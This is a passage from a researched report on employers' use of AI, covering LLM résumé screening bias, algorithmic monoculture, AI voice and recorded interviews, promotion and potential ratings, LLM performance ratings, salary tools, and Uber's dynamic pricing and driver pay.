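These figures need some caution because the models date from 2023 and early 2024, well behind those now in use. The hiring gap was also statistically significant in only two of the six models tested with gendered names and the plainest prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking the model to give its reasons and telling it to evaluate everyone fairly in line with company values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither remedy worked reliably, and asking for reasons cut the number of people hired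 by 15 to 40 percent.

Other audits differ on who benefits. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment from 2025 in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. By contrast, Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that names that sound white or male were favoured.

### Why the audits disagree

Two audits of the same model could reach different conclusions because small changes in the prompt can change the result. In Gerszberg and colleagues' tests with pronouns, GPT-3.5 showed no significant gender gap in hiring under the plain prompt, but a very clear one when the prompt asked for fairness and diversity. The researchers suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias.

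Names like Emily and Jacob also suggest an age and perhaps a race, not just a gender. If a model favours women and marks down Black men, an audit that uses mostly white-sounding names will find the preference for women but miss the penalty for Black men. The choice of résumés matters too, because a name can only change a yes-or-no answer when the candidate is near the cutoff, so an audit full of outstanding candidates may find no gap.

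An employer has to run the paired test on its own model, with its own prompt and job openings, rather than rely on the audit it trusts most. It also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Even then, swapping names catches only part of the bias. Amazon's résumé model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "captain of women's crew team", and a name swap would miss this because the phrase stays in both copies.

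Cowgill shows that a model can penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them, if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more. To measure the effect of adopting a model, the employer therefore needs to give its recruiters the same paired résumés it gives the model.

### Applications written by AI

LLMs that judge text tend to favour AI-written text, according to 2025 research by Laurito and colleagues, cited in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026). If a résumé screener shares this preference, applicants who write their own résumés get lower scores for a reason unrelated to the job. The employer can check for this by having an LLM rewrite a hundred résumés without changing any facts, then comparing the screener's scores for both versions.

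Labels can matter as much as style. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 LLMs to estimate salaries, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to a related one that mentioned AI. The estimates rose by about 10 percent, although the real AI jobs in the comparison paid only 2.7 percent more. An applicant who learns of such a preference has a reason to add AI to the title of an old job.

Once most applicants use AI to polish their résumés, good writing no longer helps the employer much in identifying suitable candidates. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants would suit the job. Before AI, 24 of those 30 sent a well-written application, and so did 14 of the other 70, so 63 percent of the well-written applications came from suitable people. If AI raises the share of applicants who send a well-written application to 90 percent in both groups, that figure falls to 30 percent, which is what the employer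 would get by picking at random.

Chatbots make some information in a job application less reliable than the rest. Cowgill's model could use verbs such as "served" and "directed" as possible signs of leadership style, and any chatbot can now supply those verbs. The models in Li and colleagues' study relied on facts that an employer can verify, such as degrees, past employers and referrals. A model trained on older résumés may therefore lose more accuracy where it relies on wording, so the employer should check those variables first.

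### When many employers use the same screener

A good applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another. That protection weakens when employers use the same model to screen applicants, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers. At first, each employer screens in its own way and wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the mistakes are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is. Then all five employers buy the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent. Each employer now makes half as many mistakes, but all five reject the same 100 people, who get no interviews.

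None of the five employers could find this in its own data, where the new model looks like an improvement. In theoretical work on algorithmic monoculture, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can suffer too, making worse hires overall when they all adopt the same tool, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. Once one firm has hired the top-ranked candidate, the next may hire better using an independent assessment than using the rest of the same ranking.

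The example exaggerates the contrast, since human recruiters share prejudices and their mistakes are never fully independent. Employers with the same vendor may also use different criteria and cut-offs. But the market is concentrated. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60 percent of Fortune 100 firms work with a single hiring analytics company, HireVue. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit, also complains of repeated rejection through one vendor's software. Switching to another vendor may not help much if both build on LLMs that give similar answers. When Fu and Shi had 12 LLMs fill in the same personality questionnaire, the answers of most pairs had a correlation above 0.7.

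Employers can reduce the problem by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random, which would also give them some of the outcome data they lack. If each of the five employers interviewed a random 5 percent of the applicants its model rejected, about 23 of the 100 would get at least one interview.

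## Interviewing job applicants

Interviews produce information that isn't in applicants' written materials, and LLMs make it cheap enough to interview every applicant instead of a few finalists. In *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, Maurer (2026) describes AI interviewers as systems that hold structured interviews by chat, voice or video, and counts them among the fastest-growing kinds of workplace technology.

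### Asking, scoring and deciding

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI interview runs on micro1, an online recruitment platform. The software turns the employer's job description into a list of skills, with an opening question for each. During the conversation, it writes follow-up questions to test the applicant's understanding of the subject and practical experience with it. An applicant for the store manager's job who mentions cutting stock losses might have to explain how she measured them.

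In an AI voice interview, one program converts the applicant's speech to text, an LLM writes the reply, and another program speaks it. Background noise or an unfamiliar accent can cause errors in the transcript, and a long pause between turns can fluster the applicant.

On micro1, an LLM uses the interview transcript to rate each of the applicant's skills on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The recruiter gets a report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a proctoring score meant to catch cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters seldom open the link.

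An employer can have AI ask the interview questions while people score the answers and make the decision. It can also have applicants record answers to fixed questions, without an interviewer, and use AI only to score them. Three field experiments divided the work between AI and people in different ways: the one by Aka and colleagues, one by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) in *Voice AI in Firms*, and one by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) in *A Brave New World of Hiring*.

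| Experiment | Who asks | Who scores | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or a recruiter | A recruiter | A recruiter |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | AI | A recruiter draws up the shortlist, then a hiring manager passes or fails each person on it |
| Avery and colleagues (recorded interviews) | Nobody | AI and recruiters, separately | Not part of the experiment |

### A large experiment with call-centre jobs

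PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as shifts, commuting and past jobs. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

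| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These figures count everyone assigned to each group, so they include the AI's failures. The voice agent had technical trouble in 7 percent of its interviews, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. In a survey, 61 percent of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48 percent had predicted lower retention.

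Leniency by recruiters does not seem to fully explain the higher offer rate in the AI group. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they scored those higher, mostly by giving a middle score where they might have given a low one. If leniency were the whole explanation, the additional hires should have been weaker and left sooner, but about 56 percent of offers in the AI group led to at least a month's work, compared with 53 percent in the human group.

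Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report, in the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Zhao and Wei point out that productivity records exist for only some of the hires, so this finding is less certain than the one on retention.

Speed may account for part of the gain. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment firms at once, and the AI interviews took place much sooner than the human ones, so PSG's applicants had less time to accept a job elsewhere first. Human interviews held equally soon might have produced some of the same gain.

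AI interviews were completed sooner but then waited longer for a recruiter to review them, which offset some of the time saved. An employer that automates its interviews should therefore measure the time from application to decision, and may need to move recruiters from interviewing to reviewing.

Among applicants who had a choice and made one, 78 percent chose the AI, probably in part because they could do that interview straight away. The procedure may also have slightly favored the AI, because it called applicants who hadn't answered in time and explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they wanted. People who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests. In language, for example, they scored 3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person.

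Fourteen percent of the invited applicants completed a survey. Respondents found the AI interviews less natural than the human ones but were about as likely to recommend the firm after either. Few reported gender discrimination, and the share was lower after AI interviews (3.3 percent) than after human ones (6.0 percent).

The results apply most directly to employers that hire constantly for similar jobs. PSG had a steady supply of openings, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone who met their standard. A retailer with one vacancy for a store manager can't make 12 percent more offers, though it might make a better choice. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited, for now, to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

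### Why consistent interviews might lead to better hires

Jabarian and Henkel's main explanation is that the AI ran its interviews more consistently while still adapting to each applicant, which they call "controlled variance". If one recruiter asks about night shifts and another forgets, two equally suitable applicants leave different impressions. The difference comes from the interviewers, so it is noise for whoever decides.

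Reducing the differences between interviewers could make scores reflect applicants' suitability more accurately, even if nobody becomes a better judge of applicants. Suppose suitability has a variance of 1, and differences between interviewers add noise with a variance of 1 to the scores. The correlation between score and suitability is then 1/√2, or 0.71. Halving the variance of the noise raises it to 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

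The transcripts support the claim about consistency. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. A blog post on the January 2026 version of the study, *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, adds that the AI followed the guide's order of topics more closely, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.33 for the recruiters. Recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough. The AI did so in about 7 percent of its interviews, and its extra questions to applicants who had failed a requirement were probably of no use.

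It is harder to show that consistency produced the better hires. If the AI's interviews were less noisy, recruiters should have relied on them more, but they relied on them less. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of an offer about 10 percentage points higher when the recruiter had held the interview, and about 7 points higher when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test. They may have distrusted interviews they hadn't held, or missed something they would have noticed in person. Noise reduction is a plausible explanation for the better hires, but the experiment doesn't separate it from speed or from the recruiters' more generous scoring.

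A consistent interviewer also repeats its mistakes, as a fixed formula does. If the AI's plan had included a bad question, all 40,000 people in its group would have been asked it.

### When AI also rates the answers

Aka and colleagues tested what happens when recruiters see the AI's ratings as well. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw only the résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, and recruiters who also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager interviewed the people shortlisted from each group without knowing which group they came from.

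The manager passed 46 percent of the applicants shortlisted by recruiters who had the report and 29 percent of those shortlisted by recruiters who didn't. Drop-out can't explain the gap, because everyone had already completed the AI interview. The recruiters with the report chose applicants who had lower résumé scores but had shown stronger skills in the interview.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior software job. The platform invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview and sent the rest straight to recruiters. The recruiters for each group shortlisted 35 people. In the AI group, 19 of the 35 passed the final interview, compared with 12 in the other group. The pass rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to above 40 points.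 The AI group also had nearly three times as many applicants, and in one of the researchers' simulations, a larger pool alone produced a gap of 4.5 points.

AI ratings seem to help most when the résumé contains little information. Using the platform's records of 4,372 earlier candidates, Aka and colleagues built models to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI's ratings raised the AUC (the chance of ranking someone who passed above someone who failed) from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. These candidates had all already got past a recruiter, so the figures may not hold for applicants in general.

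One reason for the gain is that the interview checks what applicants say about themselves. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96 percent of the skills and was stricter wherever they differed.

In both experiments, Aka and colleagues measured whether applicants passed another interview, not how they performed in the job. A programmer who talks well about code could impress the AI and the hiring manager and still work slowly. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. The hiring manager didn't know which group each finalist came from, which protects the comparison from favouritism, but independent replication would still be useful, especially with so few finalists.

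Avery and colleagues compared AI and human scores for the same 1,019 recorded interviews with applicants for programming, web design and content jobs in the United States. A commercial AI tool scored only the transcripts, while four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, who had found work after being unemployed, and who held a senior post.

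The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, stayed too close to the score for the first answer, and bunched in the middle of the scale. Shortlists based on the AI's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities.

Getting a job elsewhere doesn't show that an applicant does it well, though. Using later jobs to test the AI tool may also be partly circular, because most Fortune 100 companies used the platform that supplied it, and similar scores may have helped some applicants get those jobs.

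### Who drops out

These comparisons of scores leave out everyone who never took the interview. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, that was 75 percent of those invited. Some of them would have lost interest anyway, so the interview itself deterred fewer than 75 percent.

Avery and colleagues randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those who had to attend a live online interview with a person, 68 percent did. Only 40 percent of those who had to record their answers did so, even though they could do it whenever they liked. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is rough, but the gap between live and recorded interviews is too large to be explained by chance.

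Little of this is due to the AI itself. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would score their recording lowered completion by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking for video instead of audio made a difference of 6 points.

Many strong applicants gave up too. Among those with résumé scores in the top tenth, completion fell from 92 percent with the link to 44 percent with a recording. Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recording.

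To find out why people give up, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to record their answers guessed that the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, while those invited to a live interview guessed 21 percent. The recorded group also rated the process as less fair. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or who thought the process was less fair, said they were less likely to complete the interview.

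In Aka and colleagues' study, by contrast, résumé scores, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 22 percent of those who had completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16 percent of those who hadn't. Even people who had failed the interview were more likely to have a new job than people who had skipped it. The researchers think the interview selects people who are looking hard for work. Employers may welcome that, but they could also lose good applicants who already have a job and little free time.

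The interview also shifts work from the employer to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that the second experiment saved recruiters about 78 hours and took applicants about 4,170 hours, or roughly 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved. Most of those applicants got nothing in return, since the shortlist had only 35 places.

### Why the findings on women and on drop-out differ

Earlier research had suggested that using AI would attract more women applicants. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci invited people in late 2021 and early 2022 to complete an application for a web developer job. They told some that AI software would evaluate the application and others that the hiring team would, and changed nothing else. Telling people that AI would evaluate them narrowed the gender gap in completed applications by 36 percent,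 because more women and fewer men finished. Surveys suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from people.

The earlier experiment changed only who would assess the application, while the large fall in the later one came from having to record an interview. A woman may trust an AI to judge her fairly and still dislike talking to a camera. This would explain only part of the conflict between the results, because the later experiment also varied who would score the recording, and AI scoring did not attract more women.

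Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) found the opposite of the earlier result in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*. Participants in their online experiment wrote an application and chose whether to enter it in a competition for money. When participants knew that ChatGPT alone would judge the applications, rather than a person, the share who entered was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men. Entries also fell when a person and ChatGPT judged together, so involving a person may not reassure everyone. The fall came mainly from people who disliked competing. Women in that group entered least often, although ChatGPT rated their applications highest of any group's.

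Women's reactions to AI assessment probably depend on how fairly they expect a human to judge them. Many women in web development anticipate bias, so an AI may seem fairer to them, but participants in a general online experiment had less reason to think so. Attitudes may also have changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. None of these studies tests either explanation directly, so employers shouldn't assume that AI assessment will attract women or put them off.

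The conflict over drop-out is easier to resolve, because an AI interview can make applying easier or harder depending on what it replaces. PSG's applicants had to take an interview in any case, and the AI made it easier to arrange. At micro1, the AI interview added 30 to 40 minutes for people who would otherwise only have uploaded a résumé.

### What the employer has to choose

If a retailer with 200 applicants required everyone to record an interview, and they behaved like those in the study by Avery and colleagues, about 80 would finish, compared with about 136 if the interviews were live. The 120 who didn't finish the recorded interview would include many of the best applicants. The retailer could instead screen the résumés first, invite 20 people, and tell them how few it had invited. In the survey with invitations, people who learned that only 3 percent of applicants had been invited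 rated their likelihood of completing the interview 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for those who learned that 75 percent had.

Making the AI interview optional keeps applicants who won't talk to a machine. If most people choose the AI, as they did at PSG, recruiters still save most of their interviewing time. The employer has to make sure that applicants who ask for a person don't lose the job because their interview comes later. It should also keep recruiters from treating the choice as evidence about an applicant, because the difference in test scores between the two groups was small and every applicant had taken the test anyway.

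The completion rates do not settle the choice between live and recorded interviews, because Avery and colleagues' live interviewer was a person and neither of the other experiments compared a live AI with a recording. An employer considering both could try each on a random half of its applicants. If it uses recordings, it should check whether the scoring tool needs video. The tool that Avery and colleagues tested uses only the transcript, so requiring video would drive away applicants without adding any information that the tool uses.

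The way AI interview results are shown to recruiters can turn advice into something close to a final decision. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters could shortlist any of the 25,536 people in the AI group, but they concentrated on those who had completed and passed the AI interview. Only 287 people had the pass label. A recruiter who sees a label and a score may never learn what the other applicants said.

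Showing assessors the AI's scores is sometimes better than hiding them. In a 2024 study by Avery and colleagues, human assessors who could see applicants' names rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they could also see the AI's scores. One compromise is for the recruiter to read the transcript and write down a rating before seeing the AI's, at least for a random sample that includes people the AI rated low. The report the recruiter receives should also mark interviews that broke off for technical reasons, so that those applicants get another call instead of a low score.

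## Rating, promoting, dismissing and paying employees

Employers rate their employees and decide whom to promote, what to pay them and whom to dismiss. They have far more data about employees than about applicants, which should help a model make these decisions. But employees learn what the employer measures and change their behaviour in response, and a mistake can make them lose a job they already have.

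### How common it is

In June 2025 Resume Builder, a website for job seekers, commissioned an online poll of 1,342 American managers. It reported that about 65 percent used AI at work, and that 94 percent of those used it for decisions about their staff. Of the managers who used it for such decisions, 78 percent used it to determine raises, 77 percent to determine promotions and 64 percent to determine terminations. So roughly 48 percent of all the managers polled used AI for raises, and 39 percent for terminations.

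The meaning of "use" is also unclear. More than half of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT, and the listed uses ranged from writing training materials to dismissing people. A manager who asked ChatGPT to word a dismissal letter could have given the same answer as one who asked it whom to dismiss. About a fifth of those using AI to manage people said they let it make decisions without human input often or all the time, but these may have been small decisions.

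A similar poll in July 2026 surveyed 1,000 managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff, all at companies with more than 500 employees. Of these managers, 59 percent used AI to help decide layoffs. The closest figure from 2025 is 66 percent, so the two polls give no evidence that this use grew.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has better data from a representative survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share reporting at least one kind was 90 percent in the United States, 79 percent on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. These tools need not use AI, so a program that draws up weekly shifts would count. Software that evaluates workers was much less common outside the United States, at 35 percent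 in the four European countries and 11 percent in Japan. Across all six countries, 23 percent of managers reported tools for rewarding good work and 14 percent reported tools for punishing poor work.

Estimates for the European Union vary even more. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), lists survey estimates of the use of such software ranging from 14.5 percent of firms to 51.3 percent of workers. The gap may be partly due to the different units, since a firm with 10,000 workers counts only once in a survey of firms. Software clearly helps manage many people, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI decides a promotion or a dismissal.

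### Choosing whom to promote

Suppose the retailer wants to promote one of its department managers to run a store. It could train a model on supervisors' ratings, output, tenure or past promotions. Ratings and past promotions bring back the target problem, because both reflect supervisors' opinions. Tenure reflects who tends to stay rather than who leads well. Output depends less on opinion, but it measures how well people do their current job rather than how well they would run a store.

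Sales jobs are useful for studying promotion because firms can count what each person sells. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager. The Peter principle is a satirical idea from 1969 that people rise until they reach a job they are bad at. Workers with twice the sales were 32 percent more likely to be promoted in any given month. But among the new managers, those who had sold twice as much led each of their subordinates to sell about 6 percent less.

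That comparison alone doesn't prove that the firms chose badly, because a weak seller who wins a promotion probably has some other strength that the firm noticed. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many that month. Among them too, the strong sellers made worse managers, so the firms had apparently set a lower bar for strong sellers. The researchers estimated that promoting the people predicted to perform best as managers would have raised the average manager's contribution to subordinates' sales by 30 percent.

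Promoting top sellers may still have been worthwhile, because the prospect of promotion makes people sell harder. A firm that passes over its best seller weakens that incentive and may look unfair. Firms that already rewarded sales strongly through pay gave sales less weight in promotions. A model built only to find good managers would not account for the incentive to sell, so the employer would need another way to reward good work in the current job.

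Using a model can also make the information it relies on less reliable. In the sales data, people who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, although firms did not consistently promote them. A model would pick up that pattern, but Benson and colleagues point out that if firms started promoting people for it, workers could add colleagues who had contributed nothing. Honest staff may also shift their effort toward whatever counts for promotion. If that is only sales, a department manager who spends an afternoon training a new cashier reduces her own chances. The employer should check whether each predictor still works after staff find out about it, and give more weight to the ones that are hard to fake.

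### Ratings of potential

Many large companies ask supervisors to rate an employee's "potential" separately from performance, often on a grid called the Nine Box, which has three levels for each. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) analysed these ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Women were 7.4 percent more likely than men to get the top rating for performance but 28 percent less likely to get the top rating for potential. They were also 13 percent less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings could explain up to half of that gap. According to MIT Sloan, moving from medium to high potential raised the chance of promotion by 75 percent, compared with 27 percent for the same step in performance.

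The lower ratings underestimated women, who went on to perform better than men with the same ratings and were less likely to leave. Yet supervisors again rated the women's potential lower the following year. In the summary that accompanies their 2025 data and code, the economists attribute the lower ratings to stereotyping and to strategic retention, in which supervisors give higher potential ratings to people they are afraid of losing, who are more often men.

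A promotion model that uses potential ratings would reproduce this gap. Benson and colleagues estimated that ignoring both potential and gender would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the later performance of the people promoted, because the ratings contain useful information despite their bias. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve performance. However, supervisors who knew about the adjustment might rate women lower to offset it, and treating ratings differently by sex raises legal questions.

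### When AI scores or writes the review

If supervisors' ratings are this unreliable, an employer might ask an LLM to rate employees instead. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small model now well behind the best ones, in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*. Human raters tend to avoid low marks and put most people in the middle or just above it. With no objective standard, the LLM did much the same. When it sorted the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies into fifths by performance, it put only 0.2 percent of them in the bottom fifth. When it rated five executives at once, that share rose to just 0.8 percent.

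The LLM did far better when it had real performance data. In an earlier experiment, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each rater saw a worker's result on one page, knew that the average worker got 42.5 percent right overall, and estimated that worker's overall score. One page is weak evidence, so a good estimate stays fairly close to the average. For a worker who got three out of ten right, the LLM estimated about 36 percent, which is between the worker's 30 percent on that page and the average.

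People with the same information gave widely varying scores. They also scored workers almost 10 points higher on average when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus, while the LLM's ratings stayed the same. The LLM's errors were about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and about 13 points smaller with one. But an employer wouldn't need an LLM for this task, because Rilke and Sliwka's benchmark for a rational rating was a simple formula fitted to the data, and the LLM only came close to matching it.

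An LLM may have more to add in rating written work, because such work is harder to reduce to a formula. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of 744 pieces of knowledge work with the consensus of outside experts. The best correlation for an LLM was 0.62, against 0.50 for the pooled ratings of several people. Older models were more prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the marks for everything else. The correlations measure agreement with experts, so they don't show whether the highly rated work was worth more to an employer.

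Several large companies use AI to draft performance reviews, not to score employees. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026) describes systems at Citi and JPMorgan, and one at Boston Consulting Group that reportedly cuts writing time by 40 percent. JPMorgan still leaves decisions on pay and bonuses to managers, according to Raconteur. Saving time doesn't make a review more accurate, and Dellarocas warns that polished text can hide weak evidence. With AI, a manager who barely remembers an employee's year can submit a review as convincing as one from a manager who followed it closely.

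Dellarocas proposes that AI search for evidence instead, such as a memo in which an employee corrected a flawed assumption. The AI would link each item to the original document but never produce a rating, and employees would choose which items to include. The links would make claims easier to check, but employees have little reason to include their failures. They might also start writing memos for the AI to find. An employer can test either approach by giving it to a random half of its managers and comparing how well their reviews and the other managers' reviews predict later results.

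Employees may also respond differently to criticism from a machine. Reworked, a trade publication, reports on a study in which employees from underrepresented minorities worked harder after a bad review if it came from AI rather than a manager, while white men did the opposite.

### Setting salaries and raises

A salary tool usually starts with the job's level and looks up what other employers pay for similar work. It uses that data to set a pay range with a midpoint. For a new hire, it uses the person's experience and skills to propose a figure within the range. For a raise, it typically combines the employee's rating with their position in the range, then scales the result to fit the budget. Much of this is arithmetic that a spreadsheet can do, though a vendor may use AI to match jobs to market data or to predict who will leave.

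Suppose the midpoint for a department manager is $60,000. Ana earns $54,000 and Ben earns $66,000, and both have the same good rating. The employer's rules give a 5 percent raise to a good performer below the midpoint and 3 percent to one above it, which comes to $2,700 for Ana and $1,980 for Ben. But the budget for the two raises is 3 percent of their combined pay, or $3,600, so the tool cuts each raise by 23 percent, to about $2,080 for Ana and $1,520 for Ben.

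The employer can state and check the rules behind both raises, so fewer pay gaps go unexplained. But old gaps close slowly. Ana still earns about $11,400 less than Ben, and if she started low because a previous manager was biased, the tool will take many years to make up the difference. Any bias in the ratings also carries over into the raises. The employer therefore has to check salaries as well as raises, to see whether people at the same level with similar experience earn similar amounts.

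Applicants and employees mainly lose room to negotiate. A manager may be unable to go beyond the tool's figure for an applicant with a better offer elsewhere or an employee who has taken on extra work. If managers can override the tool, the people who ask most forcefully may get more, and unexplained pay gaps may return. Employees also lose some privacy, especially if the tool uses attendance, messages or signs that someone is looking for another job.

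These tools best suit large employers with formal job levels and many people in similar jobs. A manager without such a tool can ask a chatbot for a pay figure, but in tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, LLMs tended to recommend lower pay for women than for men with the same résumé.

If a tool predicts who will leave, an employer that wants to keep people at the lowest cost would use it to give larger raises to those likely to quit and smaller ones to those likely to stay. Supervisors at the retail chain seem to have done something similar when they gave higher ratings for potential to men who might leave. Software can set raises this way for every employee and update its predictions every day.

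### Uber's pay before and after dynamic pricing

On ride-hailing platforms, an algorithm sets the pay for every trip. In Britain, Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

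Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined what happened next in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers obtain the data platforms hold on them. The 258 drivers who took part contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
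| Driver's pay per hour, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 percent with waiting time included but by only 3 percent without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Dynamic pricing may have contributed to those waits, but so may an influx of new drivers, which drivers complained about.

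Uber kept more money even though its mean share per trip stayed at 25 percent, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. If Uber takes 10 percent of the first fare and 40 percent of the second, its average share per trip is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, rather than the £12.50 it would keep by taking 25 percent of each fare. Part of the rise from £8.47 to £11.70 is probably inflation, since Binns and colleagues mention no adjustment for it and the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022.

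Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience.

To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on the next year's. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 trips did worse on 2023 than guessing the average, which suggests that what drivers knew about which trips paid well had become much less useful. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024. So pay under the new system has patterns that drivers could learn in time, although the models had far more trips to learn from than any driver does.

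The sample is a serious limitation. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the 258 volunteers had all signed up with a group that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more complaints than most. The study also had no comparison group without dynamic pricing, so changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers could explain some of the results. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the pricing. Data on Uber's share are also missing from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, so the study has no figure for the year just before the change.

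According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did not recognise the figures and called some of the claims "totally false". It said its average share had been stable for several years, and that drivers see what a trip could earn them before they accept it. In a fuller statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber added that British drivers had earned over £1 billion from January to March, more than in the same months a year earlier. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. A stable average share is compatible with the study, as the two fares show. Uber would answer the criticism more directly by publishing pay per logged-in hour for all drivers.

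### Paying each worker the least they will accept

Critics of such systems, including the legal scholar Veena Dubal, worry that platforms will use what they know about each worker to pay the least that person will accept. Some call the result "surveillance wages". An employer that doesn't know this minimum, called the reservation wage, has to offer everyone a similar rate, so most people earn more than they would have accepted. A platform that records every offer a driver accepts or refuses could estimate the driver's reservation wage and offer little more.

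Suppose three passengers will each pay £20 for a ride, and three drivers would accept £8, £10 and £14. If the platform must pay every driver the same rate, it does best by offering £10. Two drivers accept, and it keeps £20. At £14 all three would accept, but it would keep only £18. If it knows each driver's minimum, it can pay £8, £10 and £14, and keep £28. Personalised pay can have benefits, since the third passenger now gets a ride and the third driver gets work. But no driver earns more than their minimum, and the driver who would accept £8 earns £2 less than at the single rate. Competition would limit this, because a rival platform could offer that driver £9.

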